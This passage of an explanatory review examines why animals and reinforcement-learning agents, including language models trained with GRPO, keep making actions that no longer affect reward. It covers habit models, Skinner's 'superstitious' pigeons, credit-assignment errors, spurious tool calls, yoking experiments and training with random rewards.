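where *n* is the probability of food per press, *t* is the average interval and *a* is a constant that depends on the experiment. Take an interval of 60 seconds and set *a* to 1. A rat that doubles its pressing from 6 to 12 times a minute raises its food from 0.86 to 0.92 pellets a minute. On a ratio schedule it would double its food. This may be why the mice of Pitts and colleagues kept poking when the link was broken after four days on an interval schedule.

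In Perez and Dickinson's model, the agent divides the recent past into short samples and counts its responses and outcomes in each. The correlation between the two counts drives goal-directed control. Memory holds only a few samples, and each new one displaces the oldest. The habit system uses a simpler measure, the probability that a reward closely follows a response. The outputs of the two systems add together to determine the rate of responding.

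Under these definitions, free outcomes affect the two systems differently. In the rat schedule, a press has a 0.05 chance of producing a pellet. Suppose each sample lasts 20 seconds. During training, a sample with presses in 5 of its seconds brings 0.25 pellets on average and a sample with presses in 15 brings 0.75, so the correlation is positive. Once free pellets arrive with the same probability in the seconds without a press, both samples bring 1 pellet on average. The correlation then drops to zero, apart from chance, once samples from the new schedule have filled the memory. The habit system is unaffected, because a pellet still follows a press as often as before. Pressing should therefore fall by the goal-directed share and stay at the habitual share for as long as the schedule lasts.

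The same reasoning applies to the other ways of breaking the link:

| Manipulation | Correlation of pressing with outcomes | Probability of reward right after a press |
|---|---|---|
| Free outcomes added | Falls to about zero | Unchanged |
| Action without effect (extinction) | Undefined once no outcomes remain in memory | Falls to zero |
| Omission schedule | Becomes negative | Falls to zero |
| Yoking | Falls to about zero | Falls to the level of coincidence |

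Perez and Dickinson's model needs a special rule for extinction, because a correlation between actions and rewards cannot be calculated when the number of rewards stays at zero. They list the persistence of goal-directed control in extinction among the findings that the model explains. So even in a theory that includes a habit system, an animal that keeps pressing a lever after the rewards stop need not be acting from habit.

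A lack of variation in response rate can also explain why long training produces habits. A well-practised rat that presses at the same steady rate in every sample cannot experience a correlation between its pressing and reward, even though reward still depends on pressing. The goal-directed share of its responding therefore shrinks, leaving the habitual share.

The two models differ on which break between action and reward a habit should survive. In Perez and Dickinson's model, a habit persists indefinitely when outcomes are free but fades once presses go unrewarded. In Miller and colleagues' model, reward has no direct effect on the habit, which fades only as fast as the agent takes up other actions. A habit that persisted only under free outcomes would fit Perez and Dickinson's model better.

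### The experiment with two neural networks

Moskovitz and colleagues derived something like a habit from a general principle, instead of building in a rule for it. They started from the idea that an agent generalises better if it can describe its own behaviour briefly. Their agent maximises

expected reward − λ × [*L*(π₀) + *L*(π | π₀)]

where π is a control policy that chooses the actions and π₀ is a simpler default policy. *L*(π₀) measures how complex the default is, and *L*(π | π₀) measures how much information it takes to describe the control policy to someone who already knows the default. The weight λ sets how much brevity matters relative to reward. The agent pays a price whenever its behaviour departs from the default.

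Two recurrent neural networks of the same size implement the control and default policies. In the lever experiment, each had five hidden units and received the previous action and reward as input. The control network learned by a policy-gradient method with a baseline to maximise reward minus 0.1 times its divergence from the default. The default network learned to copy the control network's action probabilities, so reward trained it only indirectly, through the behaviour it copied. Random noise on its weights and a penalty on precise weights kept it simple. The default network copies the probabilities of all actions, whereas Miller and colleagues' rule strengthens only the action taken.

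The experimenters trained agents with the payoffs described above for between 100 and 2,000 trials, in steps of 100. They then changed the payoffs, trained each agent for another 750 trials, and recorded how likely it still was to press at the end. Agents with little initial training readily stopped pressing, while those trained longer were more likely to continue. Initial training had a weaker effect when the experimenters removed the default policy.

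Moskovitz and colleagues introduce this as contingency degradation by free rewards, but their methods describe extinction with a small, certain reward for doing something else. In the changed phase of the "degradation" version, pressing is never rewarded and leisure always gives a reward of 0.1, so no free rewards are added. Their figure caption also refers to pressing after reward is "discontinued", and the peer-reviewed version, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, keeps both descriptions. In The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), Ludvig's everyday example of contingency degradation is flipping a switch when the light is broken, which is also an action without effect.

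The last row of this table adds a version with free rewards for comparison:

| Version | Pressing pays | Leisure pays | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1, half of the time | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "Degradation" as run | Nothing | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Omission as run | Nothing | 0.1 or 1.1, equally often | −0.6 |
| Free rewards | 1, half of the time | 0.1 or 1.1, equally often | −0.1 |

The mislabelling makes no difference for a policy-gradient learner that follows the average update, since the gap is −0.1 in both cases. But these networks also received the previous reward as input. That input changes abruptly in extinction, because the large rewards disappear, whereas under free rewards they continue. The experiment is therefore evidence about persistence when an action loses its effect, but the harder case of free outcomes remains open for this agent.

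### What the ablation adds

Persistence that grows with training is weak evidence for a habit component, since the softmax policy shows it too. In the same task, with a step size of 1, a softmax policy that starts from indifference and follows the average update has a 0.03 probability of pressing after 100 training trials and 750 changed ones. With 200 training trials, the final probability is 0.76, and with 500 it is above 0.99. Under omission, the curve of final probability against training trials has the same shape but rises later, passing 0.5 at 1,125 training trials instead of about 190. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) derives the same effect of saturation for other agents trained by reinforcement learning.

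The ablation is harder to explain by saturation alone. Without the default, the control policy can become at least as extreme as before, because in this algorithm the penalty for departing from the default replaces the usual entropy bonus. The agents without a default should therefore have persisted at least as much if saturation were the only cause, but they persisted less.

A short calculation shows how the default holds the agent back. With two actions, the penalty changes the gap that drives learning to

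gap − 0.1 × (θ − θ₀)

where θ and θ₀ are the log odds of pressing under the control and default policies. Suppose the default presses with probability 0.99 and stays fixed for the moment. In the "degradation" version, with a gap of −0.1, the two terms balance when θ is one unit below θ₀, so the control policy can fall only to about 0.97. Under omission the gap is −0.6, which lets θ fall six units and brings pressing down to about 0.20. The default does not in fact stay fixed, because it keeps copying the control policy, and the two drift down together. How long the agent persists then depends on how quickly its default catches up.

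Moskovitz and colleagues report that removing the default weakened the effect of training without abolishing it. Saturation could plausibly explain the remaining effect. They also compared agents with and without a default on a task where the reward probabilities of two options drifted from trial to trial. Only the agents with a default tended to repeat earlier choices regardless of reward, as rats do on the same task. This repetition is a second behavioural sign of the default, and it can be observed without breaking a contingency.

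The experiment shows that a habit component can cause an agent to persist in a useless action. But a typical policy-gradient learner has no separate network that copies its past behaviour, so the experiment does not make habit the likely explanation when such a learner persists. The nearest equivalent is a reference policy. As Moskovitz and colleagues point out, a broad class of reinforcement learning systems penalises the agent for moving away from one. If the reference policy already favours the useless action, the penalty works against the action's decline in the same way as a habit component.

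Designers may have good reasons to accept this drawback. In navigation tasks, agents with a simple default learned to reach new goals faster than agents without the simplicity penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues regard a contingency that breaks after long training as an adversarial case, in which a tendency that usually helps an agent adapt hinders it instead.

These simulations date from 2019 to 2023, and more recent work has approached habit in other ways. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) simulates between 1 and 40 sessions of training and then lowers the value of the outcome from 1 to −1. This devaluation test doesn't show how the model would respond if the action stopped affecting the outcome. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) deliberately builds a habit component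 to make decisions faster than a slow planner can. A second network, the critic, scores the habitual decisions, but it learns its scores from a value estimate the designers trained in advance. If an action later lost its effect, the critic would keep scoring it as before until someone retrained it.

### Does overtraining make actions insensitive?

The models are designed to reproduce a pattern that is less well established in animals than the modelling papers suggest. The classic evidence comes from devaluation experiments. According to the review *Investigating habits*, Adams found that animals with only moderate training pressed a lever less for a food that now made them ill. On the standard account, much longer training removes this sensitivity. Yet *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that many devaluation studies found no habit even after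 extensive training. Moskovitz and colleagues cite better evidence for the ablation, since rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region linked to habit, are partly protected from the inflexibility that long training produces.

The number of available actions also seems to matter. Perez and Dickinson describe an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson in which one group of rats chose between two levers that earned different foods, while another group had a single lever and received the second food free. All the levers ran on interval schedules. The rats trained with two levers remained sensitive to devaluation, even when tested with only one, but the rats trained with a single lever did not. Perez and Dickinson's model can explain this, because a rat that moves between levers varies its rate of pressing on each and so continues to experience a correlation between pressing and food. An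 account based on repetition alone would not predict the difference if the rats had practised equally.

Researchers have had little success in producing the overtraining effect in people. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found it with devaluation and two larger studies that failed to replicate it. Molinero and colleagues' contingency test did not show the effect in their first, second or third experiment. In the second, participants responded with the heavily practised key in 62 per cent of the available seconds and with the other key in 63 per cent. In the third, the figures were 40 and 38 per cent.

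In their first experiment, participants persisted more with a less practised key, contrary to what habit theory predicts. A third key had only two blocks of practice before its test on the first day, and participants pressed it in 48 per cent of the available seconds. Pressing of the heavily practised key fell to 38 per cent in its test on the third day, perhaps because participants had already experienced a reversal by then. The second experiment had no third key, and therefore no early reversal, and participants pressed much more in its test than in the first experiment's. If this explanation is right, earlier experience of broken contingencies affected persistence more than the amount of practice did.

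Repetition appears to build habits. Nebe and colleagues designed two tasks that varied how often people made a choice separately from how much it was worth. More frequent choices became more habitual, even in a task without external reward, which supports the central assumption of Miller and colleagues' model. The same participants also completed established habit tests, including contingency degradation, but their scores showed little relation to the new measure. A person can therefore have a habit formed by repetition without persisting once the action no longer affects the reward, and persistence in a contingency degradation test is a poor guide to the strength of the habit.

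Rats trained on sequences of actions pose a further problem for habits without values. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes an experiment in which rats learned two sequences for different rewards. Their individual responses were insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation, as if they were habits. But the rats performed a whole sequence less when its reward lost value or no longer depended on the sequence. Counting only single presses would have made their behavior look habitual, although they were still choosing between sequences based on the results.

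## Persistence as mistaken credit

A learner makes a credit error when it strengthens an action because a reward followed, even though the action did not cause the reward. Psychologists call the resulting behaviour superstition if the pairing was accidental. Free outcomes can sustain a useless action this way because some still arrive just after it.

Habits and credit errors leave different evidence. A habit can outlast the rewards that built it, but it can only preserve something the agent already does. A credit error depends on continuing rewards. Under free outcomes, it can create useless actions that nobody trained, and these should differ between training runs because rewards follow particular actions only by chance. Once rewards stop, these actions should fade, unless the learning rule makes no update without reward, as with the simplest policy-gradient rule.

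### Skinner's pigeons

The idea of superstition in animals goes back to Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, which described eight hungry birds that received food at regular intervals whatever they did. Six of them developed routines so distinct that two observers could count them and agree exactly. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner reasoned that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when food appears, and that if the next food comes soon enough, the bird will probably be doing the same thing again. An interval of 15 seconds was much more effective at producing routines than an interval of a minute, as this explanation predicts.

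One bird learned to hop from side to side. After Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping almost stopped, so a superstition can take a long time to fade. The bird started hopping again when the food returned. After a second round without food, however, it picked up a different routine, walking about the cage.

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure and recorded what each pigeon did in every second between meals. Turning and wing-flapping mostly occurred soon after food. As the next meal approached, each bird settled into a single response, nearly always pecking at the wall around the food opening. Accidental reinforcement should strengthen whatever the bird is doing when food arrives. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds usually had their heads in the food opening at that moment, but pecking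 later abruptly replaced this response. Food itself makes pigeons peck, so Staddon and Simmelhag interpreted most of the pecking as anticipation of food. They accepted that this could not explain every case, since other laboratories had seen different routines persist.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested accidental reinforcement more directly. They trained two pigeons to peck the wall for food and two to turn in circles, then delivered food regardless of what the birds did. The trained actions declined rapidly, even though they were frequent enough at first to have a good chance of coinciding with food. All four birds ended up stepping, bumping and bobbing their heads along the wall with the food hopper, as untrained birds did. In another experiment, birds that had gone 12 sessions without food resumed their old behaviour when it returned, unlike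 Skinner's bird.

Consequences still had some influence on the birds. In one experiment, approaching the hopper wall cancelled the next meal. All four birds approached it at first, but three later did so less. Timberlake and Lucas also had to explain why pigeons in earlier studies kept pecking a key after food became free. They suggested that much longer training might have made pecking dominant. In *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner stood by his original observation and called it a reliable lecture demonstration.

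A similar objection applies to artificial agents, even though they have no feeding instincts. If separately trained agents all learn the same useless action, the layout of the task or a pretrained model they share is a more likely cause than accident.

### How algorithms credit useless actions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms treat closeness in time as a sign of cause. An eligibility trace is a temporary record of an action that fades with every step. When a reward arrives, the algorithm credits each earlier action in proportion to what is left of its trace. In a simple policy-gradient version, which Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), describe as a heuristic for assigning credit, an action taken *k* steps before the reward receives

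credit = γ^*k* × reward

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent opens a valve that releases a one-point coin 50 steps later. One step before the coin falls, it touches a wall. The touch receives a credit of 0.9 and the valve about 0.005, or roughly 175 times less. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, points out that blame can go astray as well: if one wrong move ruins a long task, all the correct moves before it also receive negative credit.

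A single coincidence need not create a routine, since a policy-gradient learner's updates cancel on average when its actions don't affect reward. A learner that stores action values forms a routine more easily. Suppose all its estimates start at zero, coins fall at random, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate. The first action that happens to precede a coin gains a positive estimate, so the agent repeats it and never tries the others, which would do just as well. This is Skinner's mechanism in its simplest form, and it produces different actions in different runs. Occasional exploration weakens the preference by raising the estimates for the alternatives.

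Training for language-model agents often gives one reward for a whole attempt, which causes credit errors of another kind. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model makes several attempts at the same question and a program scores each one. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the scores. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes how GRPO applies this one number to every token, or piece of text, in the attempt. A useless tool call in a correct attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. *TAPO* (2026) addresses the reverse error, in which a useful tool call is penalised because the attempt failed for another reason.

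An invented example shows how large these errors can be. A model makes eight attempts at a question, and four of them include a useless tool call. Each attempt is correct with probability 0.6, with or without the call.

| Result within the group | Chance | Effect on the call |
|---|---|---|
| More callers than non-callers are correct | 36% | More likely |
| Equal numbers are correct | 28% | No change |
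| Fewer callers than non-callers are correct | 36% | Less likely |

Suppose three of the four callers and two of the four non-callers are correct. The group's average score is 0.625. Leaving out the division by the spread of the scores, a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.375 and a wrong one has −0.625. The callers' advantages add up to 0.5 and the non-callers' to −0.5, so training makes the call more likely even though it had no effect.

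The probability of the call drifts up and down at random from group to group. Larger batches reduce the drift. In one such group, the success rates of callers and non-callers typically differ by about 35 percentage points, but the difference averaged over 64 questions is typically about 4 points. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes the same remedy in a team video game. The agents received rewards and penalties for what other players did, which made them "susceptible to superstition", so the developers increased the batch size.

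An accidental preference can still last once it is strong. If the model begins 99 per cent of its attempts with the call, every attempt in 92 per cent of groups of eight will begin with it. The advantages within each such group add up to zero, so these groups do not change the probability of the call.

### A game-playing agent that waits in a corner

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues reported an apparent superstition in a trained agent in *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019). They used A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient algorithm with a learned baseline, on four video games designed to mislead it. In one game, Invest, the agent collects coins and can give points to three bankers. The green banker takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 time steps, the red banker takes 7 and returns 15 after 60, and the blue banker takes 5 and returns 10 after 90. The best strategy is to invest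 with all three as often as possible.

The researchers trained five agents from different random starting points, for five million frames each. All five learned to invest only with the green banker and then run to the far right of the level. Some waited in the top corner and others in the bottom one. When the banker reappeared, they ran back, invested again and returned to their corners. They would have earned more by staying next to the banker.

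Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the agent wandered off after an early investment and happened to be in the corner when the payment arrived. They see little pressure on it to stop, since the payments keep coming. The variation between corners fits this explanation, but all five agents' choice of the right-hand side does not. They also noticed that running to the corner takes about as long as the payment takes to arrive, so the agent could use its position to predict when the money will come. If so, the run may have helped the agent learn that investing pays, even though it does not affect the payment.

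The agents made a clearer credit error during training, in the opposite direction. Early on, they invested with all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. But each investment immediately lost them points, so they learned to avoid the bankers. They dropped the blue banker first, then the red and finally the green, from the longest delay to the shortest. This is the order to expect from an algorithm that gives distant rewards less credit. Only the green banker's payment came soon enough for the agents to learn its value later.

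In Invest, running to the corner never affected the payment, so the experiment shows how a useless action can arise. It does not test whether an agent persists with an action that used to work.

### Unneeded searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test with a language model in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could call a web search tool, which helps with the factual questions, and a Python interpreter, which can help with the mathematics. The reward depended only on the final answer.

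In each training run, the researchers added a cue to every question of one type and to none of the other. The search cues were a line that looked like a web-index label, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them indicated whether a question needed a search. After training, the researchers gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue and counted its searches. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level word problems.

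| Cue added to factual questions in training | DeepMath: searches with / without cue | Difference | GSM8K: searches with / without cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | +20.1 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 |

The untrained model almost never searched on these problems, and in models trained without a cue, adding one raised the search rate by less than 2 points. Many of the searches were nearly harmless. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0 per cent with the web-index line and 84.4 per cent without it, so someone checking only the final answers could easily have missed the problem.

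The equivalent experiment with Python found almost no effect. Yang and colleagues added cues such as a programming notebook header to the mathematics problems and tested the model on factual questions. For two of the three cues, Python calls on the main factual test changed by less than 1 point. The third cue raised them by 5.2 points, but it also raised them by 4.1 points in a model trained without that cue.

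Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to competence. During training, accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on the factual questions but stayed at 45 to 50 per cent on the mathematics. The model learned to use search but not Python, so the code cues had no successful tool use to become associated with. When the researchers swapped the cues, search cues on mathematics problems produced no meaningful rise in Python calls. Code cues on factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, which suggests that the cue's meaning also has to fit the tool.

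This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one tool the model learned to use and one it did not, with a single run for each condition. The strength of the pairing also mattered. For the answer-tag instruction on DeepMath, the effect was 11.7 points when 80 per cent of the cued training questions were factual, and zero when 70 per cent were. The exact threshold is uncertain because each level had only one run.

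To remove the effect, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 points for every unnecessary one. The cue then changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on mathematics did not fall. They report this only for mathematics, so the penalty may also have discouraged useful searches on factual questions.

Accidental reinforcement is an unlikely explanation for these searches. In training, the researchers deliberately paired the cue with questions that searching helped to answer. The model had correctly learned what searching achieves on factual questions but applied it to the wrong problems. The pattern was also systematic, since three different search cues all led to more searching, whereas accidental reinforcement should sometimes favour other tools or reduce searching. Larger batches would average out accidental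 credit, but they would not remove a correlation that runs through the whole training set.

The searches therefore show that the model relied on a correlated cue. They also fit the broad definition of a habit used in animal research, but the experiment did not test for a separate habit component. Rewarding only the final answer contributed to this behavior, because training never included mathematics problems with the cue and the model was never penalized for an unneeded search on them.

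### Would the reward have come anyway?

Counterfactual credit assignment tries to prevent credit errors by asking whether the agent would have received the reward if it had acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues' method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), gives each action in a situation a contribution score. In a simplified form,

contribution = P(outcome | action) / P(outcome | usual policy) − 1

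In the grid game, pulling a lever drops a coin with probability 0.05. If the agent pulls on half of the steps and waiting earns nothing, the average chance of a coin per step is 0.025, so pulling has a contribution of 1 and waiting has a contribution of −1. If coins also fall with probability 0.05 when the agent waits, both contributions are zero, so the lever gets no credit for a free coin, however soon it follows a pull.

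An agent cannot replay its life without the pull, but it can estimate the same number by looking backwards:

contribution = P(action | outcome) / P(action) − 1

If pulls are no more common before coins than at other times, pulling made no difference. In practice, the algorithm trains a neural network to infer the earlier action from the situation and the later reward.

Meulemans and colleagues tested this in a corridor where the agent can pick up a key at the start, collects apples of varying value along the way, and needs the key to open a door to a treasure at the end. With 100 steps between key and door, COCOA needed less experience than standard methods to learn to fetch the key. An earlier method, hindsight credit assignment, did poorly because it measures how much an action contributed to reaching a particular state. Holding the key is part of the state, so the method credited picking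 up the key for apples the agent would have collected anyway.

COCOA also has to tell outcomes apart. When some apples were worth as much as the treasure, a version that identified rewards only by their size did worse, but one that learned features of the rewarding objects still performed well.

The estimates are the weak point of these methods. Schubert found that hindsight credit assignment clearly outperformed the standard method when it had perfect estimates, but that its learned estimates lagged behind as the policy changed. Small samples also make the estimates unreliable. In the eight-attempt example, three of the five correct attempts included the useless call, compared with half of all attempts. The backward formula therefore gives the call a contribution of 0.6/0.5 − 1 = 0.2, the same mistake as in GRPO. Reliable estimates require many more attempts.

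Tool calls sometimes allow a more direct comparison. *TACO* (2026) scores the model's answer just before and after a call, and credits the call with the difference. A call that leaves a correct answer correct, or a wrong one wrong, gets zero credit. The difference includes the effect of any extra reasoning after the call as well as that of the tool's output.

Other methods use a language model to predict how the attempt would have gone without a particular step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to tell whether a step contributed to it or the agent was lucky. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) controls for luck by comparing actions under the same random events. This requires tools that always return the same result for the same call, or stored copies of their results.

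Even perfect counterfactual credit would stop coincidences from reinforcing a useless call but would not weaken one the model already makes. Weakening it requires a penalty, such as the one Yang and colleagues apply to unnecessary searches.

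## Language models rewarded regardless of their answers

A language model receives free outcomes when its training rewards it regardless of its answers. In one such experiment, models largely stopped giving an answer that earlier training had taught them. In others, a coin toss instead of a grader determined the rewards for mathematics answers. The models' test scores rose, and a behaviour they already showed became more common. Because the rewards did not depend on the answers in any of these experiments, something else in the training must have caused the changes.

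### Yoked dogs and passive agents

In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published an experiment in which they gave electric shocks to pairs of dogs held in harnesses. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head. Its yoked partner received shocks of the same number and duration, but pressing its panel had no effect. A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box where jumping over a low barrier ended the shock. Dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks learned to jump as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of the yoked dogs did not learn. According to the review *From helplessness to controllability*, the experiment grew out of an accidental finding by two older students in the same laboratory that dogs exposed to 64 pairings of a tone with a shock later failed to learn the jump.

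Seligman and Maier called the failure learned helplessness. They thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they revised this account, arguing instead that passivity is the default response to uncontrollable shock and that the dogs with control had learned to overcome it.

In 1964, Russell Church objected to yoking itself. The two animals in a pair differ, and each shock ends when the animal with control presses, so the timing fits that animal's behaviour better than its partner's. Testing more pairs does not help, because the timing always fits the yoked animal less well.

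Machine learning researchers have used yoking to study how agents learn from another agent's experience. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) used a method called tandem training, in which a passive agent learns from exactly the data that an active agent generates, in the same order. The passive agent had the same architecture but still failed to learn the task. In a "forked" version, both agents start from the same partly trained network, and the active one then stops learning but continues to supply data. The passive agent does not choose the actions it learns from, but the rewards in its data still depend on those actions, so the contingency is intact.

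Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, broke the link between answer and reward by yoking two copies of one language model. This avoids Church's objection because the copies start out identical. Any later differences come only from the treatment and from random draws, which don't systematically favour either copy.

### What the yoked copies stopped doing

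The first experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The model played a two-turn text game, answering A or B on each turn. Schulz first trained it by imitation to answer B and then A. The model also learned a second game, in which the right answer was A and then B, and every copy of the model kept training on it throughout.

Eight pairs of copies then trained for 64 updates, each based on eight plays of the first game. In each pair, the copy with control received a reward with probability 0.9 after B-then-A and 0.1 after any other sequence. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies also lost 0.2 points whenever they began with B, to represent the effort of pressing the panel. Training used a simple policy-gradient method that compared each play with the average of the other seven.

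The twins soon behaved very differently. The reward probability for the yoked copies in this table is calculated from what their partners earned:

| Answers | Cost | Chance of reward, with control | Chance of reward, yoked | Times given, with control | Times given, yoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A (trained) | 0.2 | 0.9 | About 0.89 | 4,039 | 634 |
| A, then A | None | 0.1 | About 0.89 | 23 | 2,369 |
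| The other two sequences | 0.2 if B comes first | 0.1 | About 0.89 | 34 | 1,093 |

Schulz treats these counts mainly as a complication, because they mean that the twins practised different answers, but they are also direct evidence about persistence. The yoked copies gave the trained answer in only 15 per cent of their 4,096 plays, or about 79 of the 512 plays per copy. If a copy had given that answer every time and then abruptly stopped, it would have stopped after about ten of the 64 updates.

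The yoked schedule closely resembles the free outcomes given to Hammond's rats. A reward still followed the trained answer about nine times in ten, but it followed every other answer just as often. Unlike in contingency degradation in the strict sense, the yoked copies never experienced a contingency that was later removed, because imitation rather than reward had established the answer.

The yoked copies stopped because B-then-A still had a cost but no longer earned them any extra reward. With control, B-then-A was worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, and the best alternative only 0.1. For a yoked copy, B-then-A was worth about 0.69 and any sequence beginning with A about 0.89. Without the cost, all four sequences would have been worth the same to a yoked copy, and the average update would have been zero, as for any policy-gradient learner at zero contingency. The cost alone did not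 make copies stop, since those with control incurred it in nearly every play.

In the trained answer, B followed by A, only the first turn carried a penalty. The yoked copies began with B in at most 42 per cent of their plays but still ended with A in 73 per cent. The part without a penalty therefore persisted more, although both parts had equally little effect on reward. A learning rule without pressure to stop would produce this difference, which a general loss of interest in the task would not explain.

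The rehearsal game complicates this comparison because it trained A as the first answer, which may have influenced the yoked copies' choices. That training cannot explain why they kept choosing A at the second turn, where the rehearsal game trained B. A yoked group without a cost would show how much of the decline depends on the cost.

### What control added to later learning

Schulz mainly asked whether control affects how fast a model learns something new. After the game, each copy kept only its weights. It then trained for 32 updates on a game with new answer symbols, once for each of the four possible target sequences. Schulz measured how much each copy improved on its own starting point, averaged over the measurements taken during training.

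The copies with control learned faster in all eight pairs. On two of the targets, they started 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points behind the copies they were paired with, but led by 9.7 and 12.2 points after four updates. Both groups were close to the maximum after 16 updates.

This result could mean that control helps or that its absence does harm. To find out, Schulz added reference copies that only rehearsed the second game and did no reward learning. The table gives the differences in improvement, in percentage points:

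| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control minus yoked, original eight pairs | 4.02 | 2.76 to 5.16 |
| Control minus yoked, eight new starting models | 3.02 | 2.47 to 3.57 |
| Control minus yoked, larger Qwen3-1.7B | 3.90 | 2.29 to 5.51 |
| Control minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |
| Second experiment: rewards following answers minus rewards assigned at random | 8.67 | 7.71 to 9.45 |

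The yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies, so yoking did not make the language models helpless, and the difference was mostly a benefit of control. This resembles the revised account of helplessness, although yoked dogs did worse than dogs that had never been shocked.

Practice could explain much of the benefit. In a replay group, each copy learned by imitating the answers of a copy with control, without receiving the rewards for individual plays. These copies improved by 3.35 points more than the reference copies, compared with 3.81 points for the copies with control. The replay group therefore gained nearly nine-tenths of the benefit without any link between answer and reward.

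In the second experiment, both copies in each of 16 pairs practiced on the same answers, which Schulz had written in advance. Each batch of eight plays had two rewards and no penalties. One copy's rewards always followed B-then-A, while the other's went to two plays chosen without regard to the answers. Both copies then learned a new three-step task, with three options at each step, by imitation. The copies whose rewards had followed their answers improved more in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points on average. They also started 2.92 points higher, which can itself affect how quickly a probability rises.

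Schulz traced the advantage in the first experiment to how strongly a training step moves a copy's answers. A linear approximation built from each copy's weights predicted the size of the advantage before the new task began. When the approximation kept each copy's own starting answers but used the same response to training for both twins, the predicted advantage almost vanished.

It remains unclear whether contingency itself produces the benefit, and Schulz leaves the question open. Rewards that follow one answer push the weights in a consistent direction, whereas random rewards push them back and forth. The replay group also received a consistent push, and it gained most of the benefit without contingent rewards. The evidence comes from a single author, two small models with only some of their weights trained, and artificial button games. The persistence results are narrower still, since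 they rest on total counts from eight pairs that all descend from one starting model.

### Mathematics graded by coin toss

Developers often train language models on mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives one point for a correct final answer and none for a wrong one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this program with a coin toss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. After 300 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

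Random rewards also worked when given to 70 per cent, 30 per cent or even 0.1 per cent of attempts instead of half, though at different speeds. Rewarding no attempts changed nothing. Llama and OLMo models, however, gained little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems newer than any of the models, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage over all the substitutes.

Shao and colleagues point out that a good model's high share of correct attempts does not explain the effect of random rewards under GRPO. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so if most of the rewarded attempts are correct, most of the penalised ones are too.

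The model increasingly used a method called code reasoning, in which it wrote Python code as part of its solution and then made up the output, since nothing executed the code. It did this in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in up to 95.6 per cent after training with random rewards. Before training, 60.9 per cent of the answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of those without. If those accuracies had stayed the same, the increase in code would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, nearly half of the observed gain.

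A further test supports a causal role for code. When the researchers made the model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

This example shows how a random reward can alter performance on hundreds of problems at once without teaching the model any individual answer. The model can respond in two general styles, one of which happens to work better, so any change in how often it uses each style affects the whole test. This does not yet explain why the change should favour the better style.

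### The clipping explanation

Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a detail of GRPO. The algorithm samples a batch of attempts and may then make several updates from it. Clipping keeps the policy from moving too far by removing the incentive for further change once a token's probability has moved more than a set amount from its old value, usually 20 per cent in either direction.

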